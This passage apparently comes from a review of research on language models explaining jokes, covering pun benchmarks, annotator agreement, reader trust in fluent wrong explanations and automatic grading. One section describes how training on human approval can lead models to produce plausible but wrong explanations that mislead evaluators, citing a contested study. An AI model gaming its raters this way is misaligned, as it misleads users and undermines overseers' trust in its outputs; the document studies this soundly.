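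Zangari and Marcuzzo tried to avoid accidental puns when they chose the replacements, but they say that some may remain and that language experts haven't fully validated the labels. They also asked the annotators about accidental puns but dropped those questions because the answers were too inconsistent. In a pilot of the main questions, the annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

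This objection is strongest for the synonyms and weakest for the random words. It is hard to find any joke in "Long fairy tales have a tendency to tick." Even on the random words alone, GPT-4o had a high error rate, finding puns that weren't there 42% of the time.

Another weakness is that the researchers designed the prompts for Llama 3.1 but used them for every model. The choice of prompt made a big difference: GPT-4o's rejection rate for sound-alikes ranged from 9% to 33% depending on the prompt, and Mistral's from 3% to 37%. Prompts written for each model might have worked better. Still, 37% was the highest rate any model reached on sound-alikes with any of the main prompts.

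PunBreak also requires only two words and two short definitions, not a full explanation. A model writing freely might detect partway through that the joke doesn't work, or it might produce a more elaborate mistake.

### Would people make the same mistake?

We don't know whether people make this mistake as often as models do, because nobody seems to have given people the same altered lines without telling them what they were. The five annotators for PunBreak saw only lines that a model had wrongly accepted as puns, and they had been told that the texts weren't meant to contain any. For the captioned pictures, three graduate students checked every item, but they were confirming that the alteration had removed the double meaning. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.78), so people can see the difference when they look for it, but that is easier than noticing it unprompted.

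Other studies suggest that people more often miss a joke than see one that isn't there. In *Words at Play* (2026), which tested models on spoken puns, the human evaluators tended to say that a sentence wasn't a pun. In *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024), annotators read tweets in a mixture of English and Hindi that earlier annotators had labelled as humorous or non-humorous. They found humor in only 48% of the tweets labelled humorous and in 16% of those labelled non-humorous. That 16% is well below the models' error rates on PunBreak, but ordinary tweets are much less like jokes than a pun with one word changed.

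Neither study asked people to explain anything. A person asked why a nonsensical line is funny might also guess, out of politeness or fear of looking slow. Researchers could test this by showing people and models the same altered lines, then asking half of each group whether each line is a joke and the other half why it is funny.

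## How do annotators tell good explanations from bad, and do they agree?

Annotators, the people who grade explanations for a study, agree almost completely on whether an explanation states a particular fact. They agree less on whether it is good enough overall, and about one verdict in five depends on which annotator gives it. When they choose between two decent explanations of the same joke, they agree only slightly more often than if they had chosen at random.

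### What the raters have to decide

Xu and colleagues gave their three annotators the narrowest task, which was to check whether an explanation correctly mentioned a pun's two words and two senses. The raters for *Comparing Apples to Oranges* scored accuracy and completeness from 0 to 5, and the crowdworkers in the New Yorker study picked the better of two explanations.

| What the raters decided | Study | Agreement |
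|---|---|---|
| Whether the explanation mentions a given word or sense | Xu and colleagues | Fleiss's kappa 0.87 |
| What is wrong with an explanation of a false pun | Zangari and Marcuzzo | Kappa 0.41, in a pilot |
| How accurate the explanation is | *Comparing Apples to Oranges* | Krippendorff's alpha 0.574 |
| How complete it is | *Comparing Apples to Oranges* | Krippendorff's alpha 0.553 |
| Whether it passes, with at least 4 on both scales | *Comparing Apples to Oranges* | 80.5% |
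| Whether a person's or GPT-4's explanation is better | Hessel and colleagues | Gwet's coefficient 20.9 out of 100 |
| Whether GPT-4's or GPT-3's explanation is better | Hessel and colleagues | Gwet's coefficient 86.4 out of 100 |

These figures aren't directly comparable. Fleiss's kappa measures how much more often raters choose the same category than they would by chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha compares the raters' disagreement with the amount expected by chance, and can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 0 and 5. Gwet's coefficient also corrects for chance, but its estimate of chance agreement is lower when most votes go the same way. The 80.5% is a percentage that isn't corrected for chance.

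The 0.87 is high partly because the annotators had little to judge on this question. The dataset gave each pun's words and senses, so they only had to look for them in the explanation. In a homographic pun the two words are the same, so two of the four checks are identical. Zangari and Marcuzzo criticise the study for lacking detailed evaluation guidelines, but the annotators hardly seem to have needed any for this question.

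Zangari and Marcuzzo's own annotators also looked at pairs of words and meanings, but they had to decide whether the line supported each meaning and whether the two words were really alike. That is harder than finding a word in an explanation.

### Close calls between two explanations

In the New Yorker study, the three judges split on 83 of the 130 captions when they compared the researcher's explanation with GPT-4's. Three people choosing at random would agree unanimously a quarter of the time and split on about 97 captions, so the judges agreed only a little more often than chance.

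We can reconstruct all the votes from the published results. The human explanation won 88 captions, 39 of them unanimously, so it won the other 49 by two votes to one. GPT-4's explanation won 8 unanimously and 34 by two to one. In total, the human explanation got 249 of the 390 votes, or 64%. The last column below shows the results we would expect if judges ignored the caption and voted for the human explanation 64% of the time.

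| Votes for the human explanation | Actual captions | Coin tosses | Judges with a fixed 64% preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 | 16 | 34 |
| 2 | 49 | 49 | 57 |
| 1 | 34 | 49 | 33 |
| 0 | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| Split votes in total | 83 | about 97 | 90 |

The actual votes look a lot like the last column, and chance could easily explain the difference between 83 splits and 90. The judges clearly preferred the human explanations overall, but we can learn little from their votes about which captions GPT-4 explained well.

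The agreement score for these same votes depends heavily on the statistic used. Both Gwet's coefficient and Fleiss's kappa use the formula (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is how often two judges agreed and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Here *p*ₒ is 0.574. If π is the human explanation's share of the votes, Gwet sets *p*ₑ at 2π(1 − π), which is 0.462 and gives the published 0.209. Fleiss sets it at π² + (1 − π)², which is 0.538 and gives 0.08. So the gap between the New Yorker judges and the pun annotators is even wider than it appears in the table.

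Agreement was much higher when one explanation was clearly worse. When the same kind of judges answered the same question about GPT-4 and GPT-3, the coefficient was 86.4, which implies that they split on only about 20 of 128 captions. Pairs with similar win rates can also differ in agreement. The larger version of T5 beat the smaller one in 68.5% of comparisons, almost the same as the human win rate against GPT-4, but the coefficient was 45.9 for the two T5 models and 20.9 for people against GPT-4.

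### Scores, passes and fails

For *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, one researcher scored all 4,800 explanations, and two computer science students independently scored 320 of them. (An appendix gives the number as 240, but eight models each explained ten jokes of each of four types, which makes 320.) About 82% of the accuracy scores and 84% of the completeness scores were within a point of each other, but one point can decide whether an explanation passes. Raters who agree on what is missing can still disagree on whether it is minor, which earns a 4 for completeness, or important, which earns a 3.

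The students' scores correlated with the researcher's at 0.765 for accuracy and 0.795 for completeness, which looks better than the alphas. If one rater marks everything a point lower, the correlation stays high but alpha falls, so some of the disagreement may be about how strictly to mark rather than which explanations are better. Both sets of scores also put the four types of joke in the same order of difficulty, so the study's broad comparisons are more dependable than its score for any one explanation.

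The researcher took about 30 seconds to rate each explanation, or about 40 hours for 4,800, and the students took about 34 seconds per explanation. Most of that time would go on reading the joke and roughly 100 words of explanation, leaving little for looking up an unfamiliar reference.

Agreement was similar in Saakyan and colleagues' study of pictures and figurative captions. The published percentages imply that its two annotators agreed on whether an explanation was adequate in 71% to 79% of cases, depending on the model.

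### Chinese jokes

The two Chumor studies used jokes from Ruo Zhi Ba, a Chinese forum similar to Reddit, to study different questions. The first, *Chumor 1.0* (He, He and colleagues, 2024), compared human explanations of 1,951 jokes with explanations by GPT-4o and by ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. One of the researchers wrote all the human explanations, each two sentences long, and the models had the same limit. Three native speakers judged each pair in random order and could call it a tie.

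A later version of the study, He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Chumor 2.0*, gives the full results. The human explanation won between 54% and 60% of comparisons, depending on the model, while the model's won 2% to 3%. Another 32% to 38% were ties, and in the remaining 5% to 6% the three judges all gave different answers. (The paper's introduction puts the models' win rates at 6.2% and 5.3%, but in its chart these appear to be the undecided cases.)

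Pairs of judges gave the same answer 61.4% of the time. Chance would produce about 45% to 50% agreement if the individual votes were divided in roughly the same proportions as these results. He et al. call the agreement "decent", given how subjective humour is. The New Yorker judges couldn't choose a tie. If they could have, some of their 83 split votes would probably have become ties.

Although the order was random, the judges may have been able to tell which explanation was human. The papers describe them as six college students, but the list of contributions credits seven of the researchers with this work. Each judge read about 300,000 characters of text, and the same colleague wrote every human explanation in it. Three of the model explanations printed in the 2025 paper begin with the same phrase, "The humor in this joke lies in". This doesn't show that the judges were unfair.

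Five of the researchers, all native speakers, read 3,339 explanations by ERNIE and GPT-4o. They labelled an explanation good if it fully explained the joke and bad if it explained it only partly or not at all, and a majority vote settled each label. About 44% were good. Error rates elsewhere in the paper imply shares of about 51% for ERNIE and 33% for GPT-4o.

So the models often explained the joke fully but almost never beat the human explanation. Both results would make sense if a model's explanation usually tied with the human one when it was complete and lost when it wasn't. A reader who saw only the preference test might conclude that the models could hardly explain these jokes.

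Three native speakers unfamiliar with the project then labelled 200 of the explanations. On average, they matched the majority label 78.3% of the time, close to the 80.5% for English jokes. The paper doesn't report how often the original five agreed with each other.

The best of ten models from 2024 scored 60.3% at reproducing the labels, while calling every explanation bad would have scored 56.5%. Most of the models approved far too many bad explanations. When asked for a direct answer, GPT-4o approved 80% of the explanations that people had labelled bad.

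### Filling in what the explanation leaves out

People can be lenient too, as one explanation labelled good suggests. In the joke it explains, someone asks, "You picked a thousand tons of corn all by yourself?!" and the other person replies that they *xiā bāi*. *Bāi* is the verb for breaking corn off the stalk, and *xiā bāi* means talking nonsense. ERNIE's explanation mentions a pun and an exaggeration revealed by the reply, but it doesn't identify the word or give its two meanings.

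An element check would have marked both senses of the pun as missing from the explanation. A Chinese speaker who already gets the joke can easily overlook the omission, because the word "pun" is enough to remind them of both senses, but someone who needed the explanation would still be puzzled.

GPT-4o made the same mistake when grading an explanation of another joke, in which a cannibal chef checks the ingredients and remarks that there are plenty of adults but not many children. The words for "plenty of adults" are also a set phrase meaning that generous people are forgiving. The explanation missed this pun, and GPT-4o noticed the pun when it reasoned step by step but still decided that the explanation covered everything.

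### Who is able to judge?

A rater has to understand a joke well enough to notice what an explanation gets wrong or leaves out. In one of the Chumor jokes, Xiaoming gets hair extensions during the first lunar month and his uncle comes back to life. According to a Chinese superstition, getting a haircut in that month kills your uncle, so extensions should do the opposite. GPT-4o explained the joke as a pun on hair extensions and a New Year custom of receiving blessings. A rater who didn't know the superstition could easily accept this explanation, because it accounts for the hair and the month.

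Some errors need less knowledge to catch. One joke claims that a five-step snake is twice as dangerous as Li Bai, an eighth-century poet. The snake's name suggests that its victims die within five steps, and a line by Li Bai describes killing one man every ten steps. GPT-4o wrote that "Li Bai" sounds like the Chinese for "two steps". Anyone who speaks Chinese would know this is false, and even someone who doesn't might notice that it fails to explain "twice as dangerous", since five isn't twice two. But a rater would need to know the poem to give the correct explanation.

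Raters sometimes need to know more than the joke's language to judge an explanation. In another joke, the general Cao Cao asks his officer what he saw from the city tower, and the officer says he saw Ma Dai, another general. In Chinese, "saw Ma Dai" sounds like *chotto matte*, Japanese for "wait a moment". GPT-4o connected the name with a Chinese swear word that sounds something like it. A Chinese rater who knew no Japanese might well think this was the joke.

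One person sorted the models' errors in 200 of these cases and found that 29.5% of GPT-4o's explanations and 10.5% of ERNIE's showed a lack of cultural knowledge. Raters without this knowledge would probably have missed many of these errors and rated GPT-4o higher.

The writer in the New Yorker study skipped captions they didn't understand, but the judges couldn't skip the ones they didn't understand. Neither explanation of the boxer at the piano mentioned *On the Waterfront*, and a judge who also missed the reference would have had no reason to mark them down for leaving it out.

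Ordinary readers may not get every caption. In Hessel and colleagues' matching test, three people, two of them researchers on the project, picked the right caption for a cartoon from five options 94% of the time. People without special expertise scored 53% in Vural and colleagues' matching test. The two tests weren't identical, so expertise may not explain the whole gap.

Researchers also make mistakes about jokes. An appendix to *Comparing Apples to Oranges* discusses a joke that Barack Obama smoked weed when he was growing up and is now "Unemployed with two kids and recently evicted". According to the appendix, this refers to Obama losing the presidency to Donald Trump. But Obama never ran against Trump, and left office because he had served the two terms the law allows. A rater who remembered only that Trump came next would probably give this explanation full marks for accuracy.

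### Relying on one person

Several of these studies each depend heavily on one person. One researcher produced the main scores in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, and in the New Yorker and Chumor studies, one researcher per study wrote most or all of the human explanations. The Chumor study used a single writer for quality and consistency, citing the New Yorker study's poor results with crowdworkers.

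A single rater has advantages for comparing models, because a strict rater lowers every model's scores and may hardly change the ranking. But the share of explanations that pass depends on how strict that rater is. A single rater's gaps in knowledge also affect every score in the same direction, so grading thousands more explanations doesn't average them out. That makes the 320 explanations the students scored useful, though two students with similar backgrounds could miss the same references.

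### Is it an error or another reading?

Some disagreements have a right answer. If one rater accepts that "Li Bai" sounds like "two steps" and another doesn't, the first is wrong. A rater who overlooks a word in the explanation is also wrong. Most disagreements in an element check are probably mistakes like these, and taking the majority view, as Xu and colleagues did, is a sensible way to correct them.

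Other disagreements are about standards. Two raters may both notice that the explanation of the corn joke never gives the pun's meanings, but only one may think this matters. Xu and colleagues note that some people prefer detailed explanations and others prefer short ones. Neither group has misread the joke, and clearer instructions would remove much of this disagreement. For example, a rater told to imagine a reader who doesn't get the joke would have to fail the corn explanation.

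Many jokes have a double meaning, and an explanation of such a joke needs to include both meanings. In one Chumor joke, Xiaowang books a flight to Beijing and saves Zhang Fei, a famous ancient general, a lot of money. The Chinese for the first part can mean either that Xiaowang booked a ticket to fly to Beijing or that Xiaowang booked Zhang Fei's ticket there. If one rater sees only the first meaning and another sees only the second, neither has a valid reading, because each is missing half of the joke.

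Two readings of a joke are both valid if each explains the whole joke and nothing in it rules either out. The New Yorker cartoon of a man planting seedlings in his cubicle is probably an example. Its caption is "The third quarter is going to be delicious". He could be speaking as a gardener, using business language to say when his vegetables will be ready. He could also be speaking as a businessman, predicting excellent profits in words that suit his new hobby. A rater could reasonably prefer either reading. The human writer took the caption to be about juicy gossip, which is a weaker reading because nothing in the cartoon suggests it.

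People can also disagree about what a joke is aimed at. In one joke from *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, skipping vaccines lowers a child's chance of being autistic by raising the chance that the child is dead. The appendix describes this as deadpan humour about the higher death rate of unvaccinated children. Another reader might say that the joke mocks the false claim that vaccines cause autism, and that a complete explanation has to mention this. Both descriptions are true, but raters who disagree about which facts are required will give the same explanation different completeness scores.

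None of these studies reports how much of its disagreement was of each kind, and the agreement statistics can't be used to separate them. A majority vote also overrides a rater in the minority whether that rater made a mistake or spotted a second valid reading.

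## Why do readers accept a fluent explanation that is wrong?

Readers can easily see how long an explanation is, how confident it sounds and whether it contradicts itself. Checking whether it is true takes more work, and in experiments many readers don't do it. They accept wrong answers more readily when the explanations are longer and more confident, and when they do catch a mistake, it is often because the explanation contradicts itself. The experiments described here used trivia, science questions, news headlines and similar material, but no jokes, and mostly tested models from 2022 to 2024, so applying the results to jokes is an inference.

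### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed each of 301 people in the United States a model's answers to 40 questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time on the questions chosen for the study.

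The researchers varied the length of the explanations for 179 of the participants. Each answer came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still in those with long ones. The Bayes factor for long against short was 25, meaning the results were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it didn't.

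Longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often participants trusted a randomly chosen right answer more than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the researchers found no evidence of a real difference. With the models' default explanations, participants scored about 0.6, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that readers didn't get from the explanations.

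Self-rated expertise didn't seem to help much either. Participants who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were no better at spotting the model's mistakes in it.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people were reading shallowly and using length as a cue. They cite older research on persuasion with similar results, and a study of peer review in which longer reviews seemed more informative even though they contained the same information. Length can be a reasonable cue with people, since someone who knows a subject can usually say more about it, but it is a poor cue with language models because they can write 100 words in support of almost anything.

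### What an explanation adds to a wrong answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether people accept a wrong answer more readily when it comes with an explanation. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with two possible answers, and showed them the answers of an imaginary chatbot called Theta, half of which were wrong. ChatGPT had written explanations for both the right and the wrong answers. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

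| What came with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own. Agreement rose from 78.2% to 82.8% with explanations, a difference small enough to be chance. But explanations also raised agreement when there were links, and across both comparisons the rise is nearly seven points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

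When there were no links, participants rated how well the explanation justified the answer almost the same for right answers (5.52 out of 7) as for wrong ones (5.51). Adding an explanation to a wrong answer without links also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

An earlier experiment found a larger effect. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims for a game in which the aim was to fool the reader. There were five kinds of help, with 16 crowdworkers for each, and the explanations came from the mid-2023 version of ChatGPT, which was right about 78% of the claims. These are the shares of claims that the crowdworkers judged correctly:

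| Help | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People did 14 points worse with a wrong explanation than with no help, though the groups were so small that this figure is only a rough estimate. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. When they gave their reasons, they often said the explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted from Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

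Some of the effect in this experiment could come from ChatGPT's verdict of "true" or "false" rather than its explanation, since the crowdworkers who had no help saw no verdict. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, separated the two effects. Their 1,192 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw a verdict from an AI system, and could then change their rating. Among the roughly half who rated news headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. When GPT-3 also gave a reason, belief moved a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the wrong direction, a little under half the effect of the verdict alone.

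As in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable had no advantage. They were slightly more likely than others to believe a false headline when it came with a misleading explanation. The researchers had kept only GPT-3's better explanations, so its ordinary output might have been less persuasive.

Fact-checking explanations is hard even for researchers. Danry and colleagues each checked the material independently, after instruction from a professional fact-checker, but one of the trivia examples they print is wrong. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and it labels the explanation that the box is painted matte black as honest and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange. This may only be a slip in the printed example, and the results above come from the headlines, not the trivia.

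Danry and colleagues also found that misleading explanations changed people's minds more than honest ones did. Later work doesn't clearly support this. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise or lower belief substantially, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. Very large changes were more common when the model argued against the theory, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for it. However, participants found the model more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. The study tested whole conversations, which give a model more chances to persuade than a single explanation does.

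### Confident wording

Tone has an effect of its own. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to vary the style, including cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive writing. Crowdworkers then marked whether each text contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample more carefully themselves.

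The researchers found factual errors in 24.6% of the authoritative texts, while the crowdworkers found them in only 2.2%. For the cautious texts, the figures were 12.5% and 7.1%. If all the crowdworkers' marks were correct, they caught more than half of the faulty cautious texts but only about one in eleven of the faulty authoritative ones. The comparison is imperfect because the cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, and the researchers who checked the texts had also written the instructions.

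A reader's general impression of a text can also affect how they judge its facts. In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues paired some requests with texts written for other requests. Crowdworkers correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though the mismatch didn't make the texts any less accurate. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an opinion of the whole text and then judge its details accordingly. A reader impressed by an explanation's style could make the opposite mistake and overlook an error.

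### How training on approval can reward plausibility

Developers often train models on people's opinions of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe how this can go wrong by distinguishing three scores. *R*\* is whether the answer is correct, *R*^human is whether a person with limited time approves of it, and *R*^train is the score used in training. For explanations of jokes, the process would work like this:

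1. People read pairs of explanations and choose the better one. Some of them don't know the reference in the joke, or are in a hurry, so they sometimes choose a plausible explanation that is wrong.
2. Asking people about every new explanation would cost too much, so developers train a second model to predict their choices. Its predictions are *R*^train, and it learns the raters' mistakes along with their good judgments.
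3. Developers then adjust the language model so that it writes explanations with a higher *R*^train.
4. Correctness counts only as far as it affects the prediction. If a confident tone or a neat structure also raises the score, the model learns to produce those as well.

An invented example shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose raters approve of 90% of correct explanations, 80% of plausible but wrong ones, and 20% of clumsy, wrong ones. A model writes 100 explanations: 60 correct, 20 plausible but wrong, and 20 clumsy and wrong. The raters approve of 54 + 16 + 4 = 74. Approval rises to 88 if training makes the clumsy explanations correct, and to 86 if it only makes them plausible.

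So the model can get almost all of the reward without explaining any more jokes correctly. It may also be easier for a model to make its explanations more plausible than to make them correct. A model has to recognise the Tide Pod Challenge to explain the joke about laundry detergent, but it can make "messy eaters" sound better just by improving the wording.

Wen and colleagues reported that this happened in practice, but their result now looks doubtful. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. In one version of the question task, evaluators with three minutes per question accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it, while the model's accuracy barely improved. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found major bugs that made the training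 unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments, ran it again, and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but it is still uncertain how much ordinary training has this effect.

The evidence that raters reward confidence is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a text seemed and its overall quality rating. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, because good answers may also be more assertive. Llama 2, which had been trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality, but the two models also differed in other ways.

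A model may also make plausible mistakes even if it has never had feedback from human raters. Steyvers and colleagues point out that a model writes one word after another. Once it has given an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports that answer, whether or not it is right. For example, a model that has begun by saying that a pun depends on "splice" will tend to continue with an explanation that fits "splice".

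### When readers do catch mistakes

Self-contradiction is the best-documented sign that an explanation is wrong. When crowdworkers in the study by Si and colleagues recognized a wrong explanation, they had most often noticed that it contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). One claim they checked was that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx.

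Kim and colleagues similarly found that people agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, which appeared in 3 of ChatGPT's 12 explanations for wrong answers, so the difference may be partly due to those three questions rather than the contradictions.

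Even 69.7% is high. In one of the three, Theta's answer put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half.

Readers can also notice when a reason doesn't support its conclusion. Danry and colleagues found that misleading explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less on the five-point scale when the reasoning was logically invalid. People also pay attention to expressions of doubt, and in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence considerably. When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's own probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

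Seeing the case for both sides helped crowdworkers with the claims ChatGPT got wrong but hurt them with the claims it got right, as the second table shows. On those figures, showing both sides would improve overall accuracy only if the model was right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so a single explanation was better on average.

### Is the language of newer models really fluent?

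A "fluent" text is usually one that is grammatical and well organised, but it can still be hard to read. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied chats, coding sessions and essays by recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.5. They counted features that slow readers down in psychological experiments, such as nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), long strings of nouns, and verbs like "bites" or "swallows" with a subject that isn't alive.

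All nine leading or near-leading models used rare word combinations and inanimate grammatical subjects more often than human writers did. Most also put related words further apart. The researchers then translated the models' text into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. Many of the difficult features became less common, so the models could have said the same things more simply.

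The researchers think the cause may be training on mathematics and code, which rewards a right answer whether or not anyone can follow it. Limits on length could then push a model towards denser language. To test this, they trained a small version of Qwen2.5 to describe events and penalised it for using more words. It learned to leave out optional words such as "that", even in constructions that weren't part of the training. Training on human feedback may have the opposite effect, since it has tended to reward longer answers.

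*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) also suggests that models' text is harder to read than human text, with a longer predicted reading time per word. The models used longer and rarer words, but each word was 6.5% easier to predict from the words before it on the study's measure, which should make reading easier. This greater predictability seems to conflict with the rare combinations that Clark and colleagues found, though the two studies measured predictability differently.

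Both studies analysed text and did not time or test readers. Clark and colleagues also found smaller effects in essays, which the models wrote in a single reply, than in long chats and coding sessions. An explanation of a joke is usually a short, single reply, so the effects may be smaller there too. The problem may also be shrinking, since Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult features than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons.

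If newer models do explain jokes in denser language, it isn't obvious whether readers would accept more mistakes. Some might slow down and notice a problem, while others might assume that a difficult explanation must be clever.

### What should carry over to jokes

The effects of length and tone seem likely to apply to explanations of jokes too, because they don't depend on the subject. They arise when a reader can't easily check an explanation, which is often the case with jokes. For example, "Teenagers are known for being messy eaters" sounds confident because "are known for" suggests that everybody already agrees. The pun comparisons also suggest that presentation affects how readers judge explanations of jokes, since a tidy layout may have helped the models.

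The comparison between answers with and without an explanation is harder to apply to jokes. In the experiments, people judged an answer, such as "true" or "no", and the explanation only supported it. When someone asks why a joke is funny, the explanation is the answer, so the only other thing they can accept or reject is the assumption that the joke is funny.

Looking for contradictions will probably help readers less with explanations of jokes, because many of the most misleading ones don't contradict themselves. The "messy eaters" explanation and the claim that "splice" can mean adding toppings to a pizza are both internally consistent, but they conflict with facts about the world or the language.

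A wrong explanation can be easier to notice for a joke than for trivia, because a correct one often makes the odd part of the joke suddenly make sense. Someone who reads that "peace" sounds like "piece" can look back at the puzzle and see that the explanation fits. Someone who reads a figure for the population of Brazil has no similar way to check it. A reader who has been told that the joke depends on two meanings of "puzzle" might feel that it still doesn't quite make sense, and keep looking for another explanation.

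This feeling is unreliable when the joke depends on something the reader has never heard of, as the detergent joke does. People who ask for an explanation mostly didn't get the joke, so they are more likely than the judges in a study to not know the fact they need to spot the mistake.

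## Can a model grade explanations reliably?

A model can usually judge whether an explanation states a particular fact if it is given the fact to check for. In HumorBench, the 2025 cartoon test, GPT-4o's verdicts matched people's 92% of the time. Models are less reliable when they score an explanation as a whole, and some are biased towards their own output. Simpler automatic methods, which count the words an explanation shares with a human-written one, are a poor guide to quality.

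### Counting shared words

ROUGE-1 is one of these simpler measures. It takes the number of words that an explanation shares with a human reference, doubles it, and divides by the total number of words in the two texts. BLEU does something similar with runs of up to four words. Suppose the reference for the "missing peace" joke is this:

> "Peace" sounds like "piece". A puzzle makes us expect a missing piece, but the line has "peace", so life is missing tranquillity.

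| Invented explanation | Correct? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The reference itself, with "peach" in place of "piece" | No | 0.91 |
| The pun swaps "piece", which you would look for in a jigsaw, for "peace", meaning calm. | Yes | 0.21 |

The first explanation gets the pun wrong but shares 20 of its 22 words with the reference. The second is right but shares only four: "the", "a", "piece" and "peace".

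Real scores are not much more informative. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, the average ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.40 for topical jokes to 0.43 for one kind of pun, although the human rater found that the models had much more trouble with topical jokes. These averages seem to be GPT-4o's alone, since they match its figures in the appendix, where the labels for the two kinds of pun are swapped. The researchers say such metrics aren't well designed for this task.

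Word-overlap metrics are worse at comparing models. On non-topical Reddit jokes, the 8B version of R1 got a higher ROUGE-1 score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.36 against 0.33), but the human rater rated it the worst of the eight models. Gemini wrote short explanations, which have fewer chances to share words with the reference. Llama 3.1 70B beat GPT-4o on BLEU for all four types of joke, but the human rater preferred GPT-4o.

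Hessel and colleagues found the same thing with New Yorker captions. GPT-3 scored 5.07 out of 100 on BLEU and GPT-4 scored 4.99, but people preferred GPT-4's explanations in 93% of comparisons. BLEU did identify really bad explanations, with a score of 2.04 for the smallest version of GPT-3, whose explanations were close to nonsense.

### Model judges compared with people

A model judge reads the explanation, so it can accept a paraphrase. Three studies of jokes report how well one matched people.

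| Study | Judge | What it decided | Answer it could see | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4 | Which of two explanations of a pun is better | The pun's two senses | 88.3% |
| *Comparing Apples to Oranges* | Qwen2.5-72B | Accuracy, from 0 to 5 | A human explanation | Correlation of 0.641 |
| *Comparing Apples to Oranges* | Qwen2.5-72B | Completeness, from 0 to 5 | A human explanation | Correlation of 0.602 |
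| Narad and colleagues | GPT-4o (August 2024) | Whether a required element is stated | The element | 92% |

All three judges received the answer in some form. Without it, GPT-4o approved 80% of the bad explanations in the Chumor study of Chinese jokes.

Whether 88.3% is good enough depends on which explanations the judge's mistakes favoured. Suppose that, ignoring ties, people would choose a model's explanation exactly half the time. The judge would also choose it half the time if its mistakes favoured both sides equally, but almost 62% of the time if they all favoured the model's tidier layout. The model would then seem clearly better than people. Xu and colleagues don't report which side the mistakes favoured.

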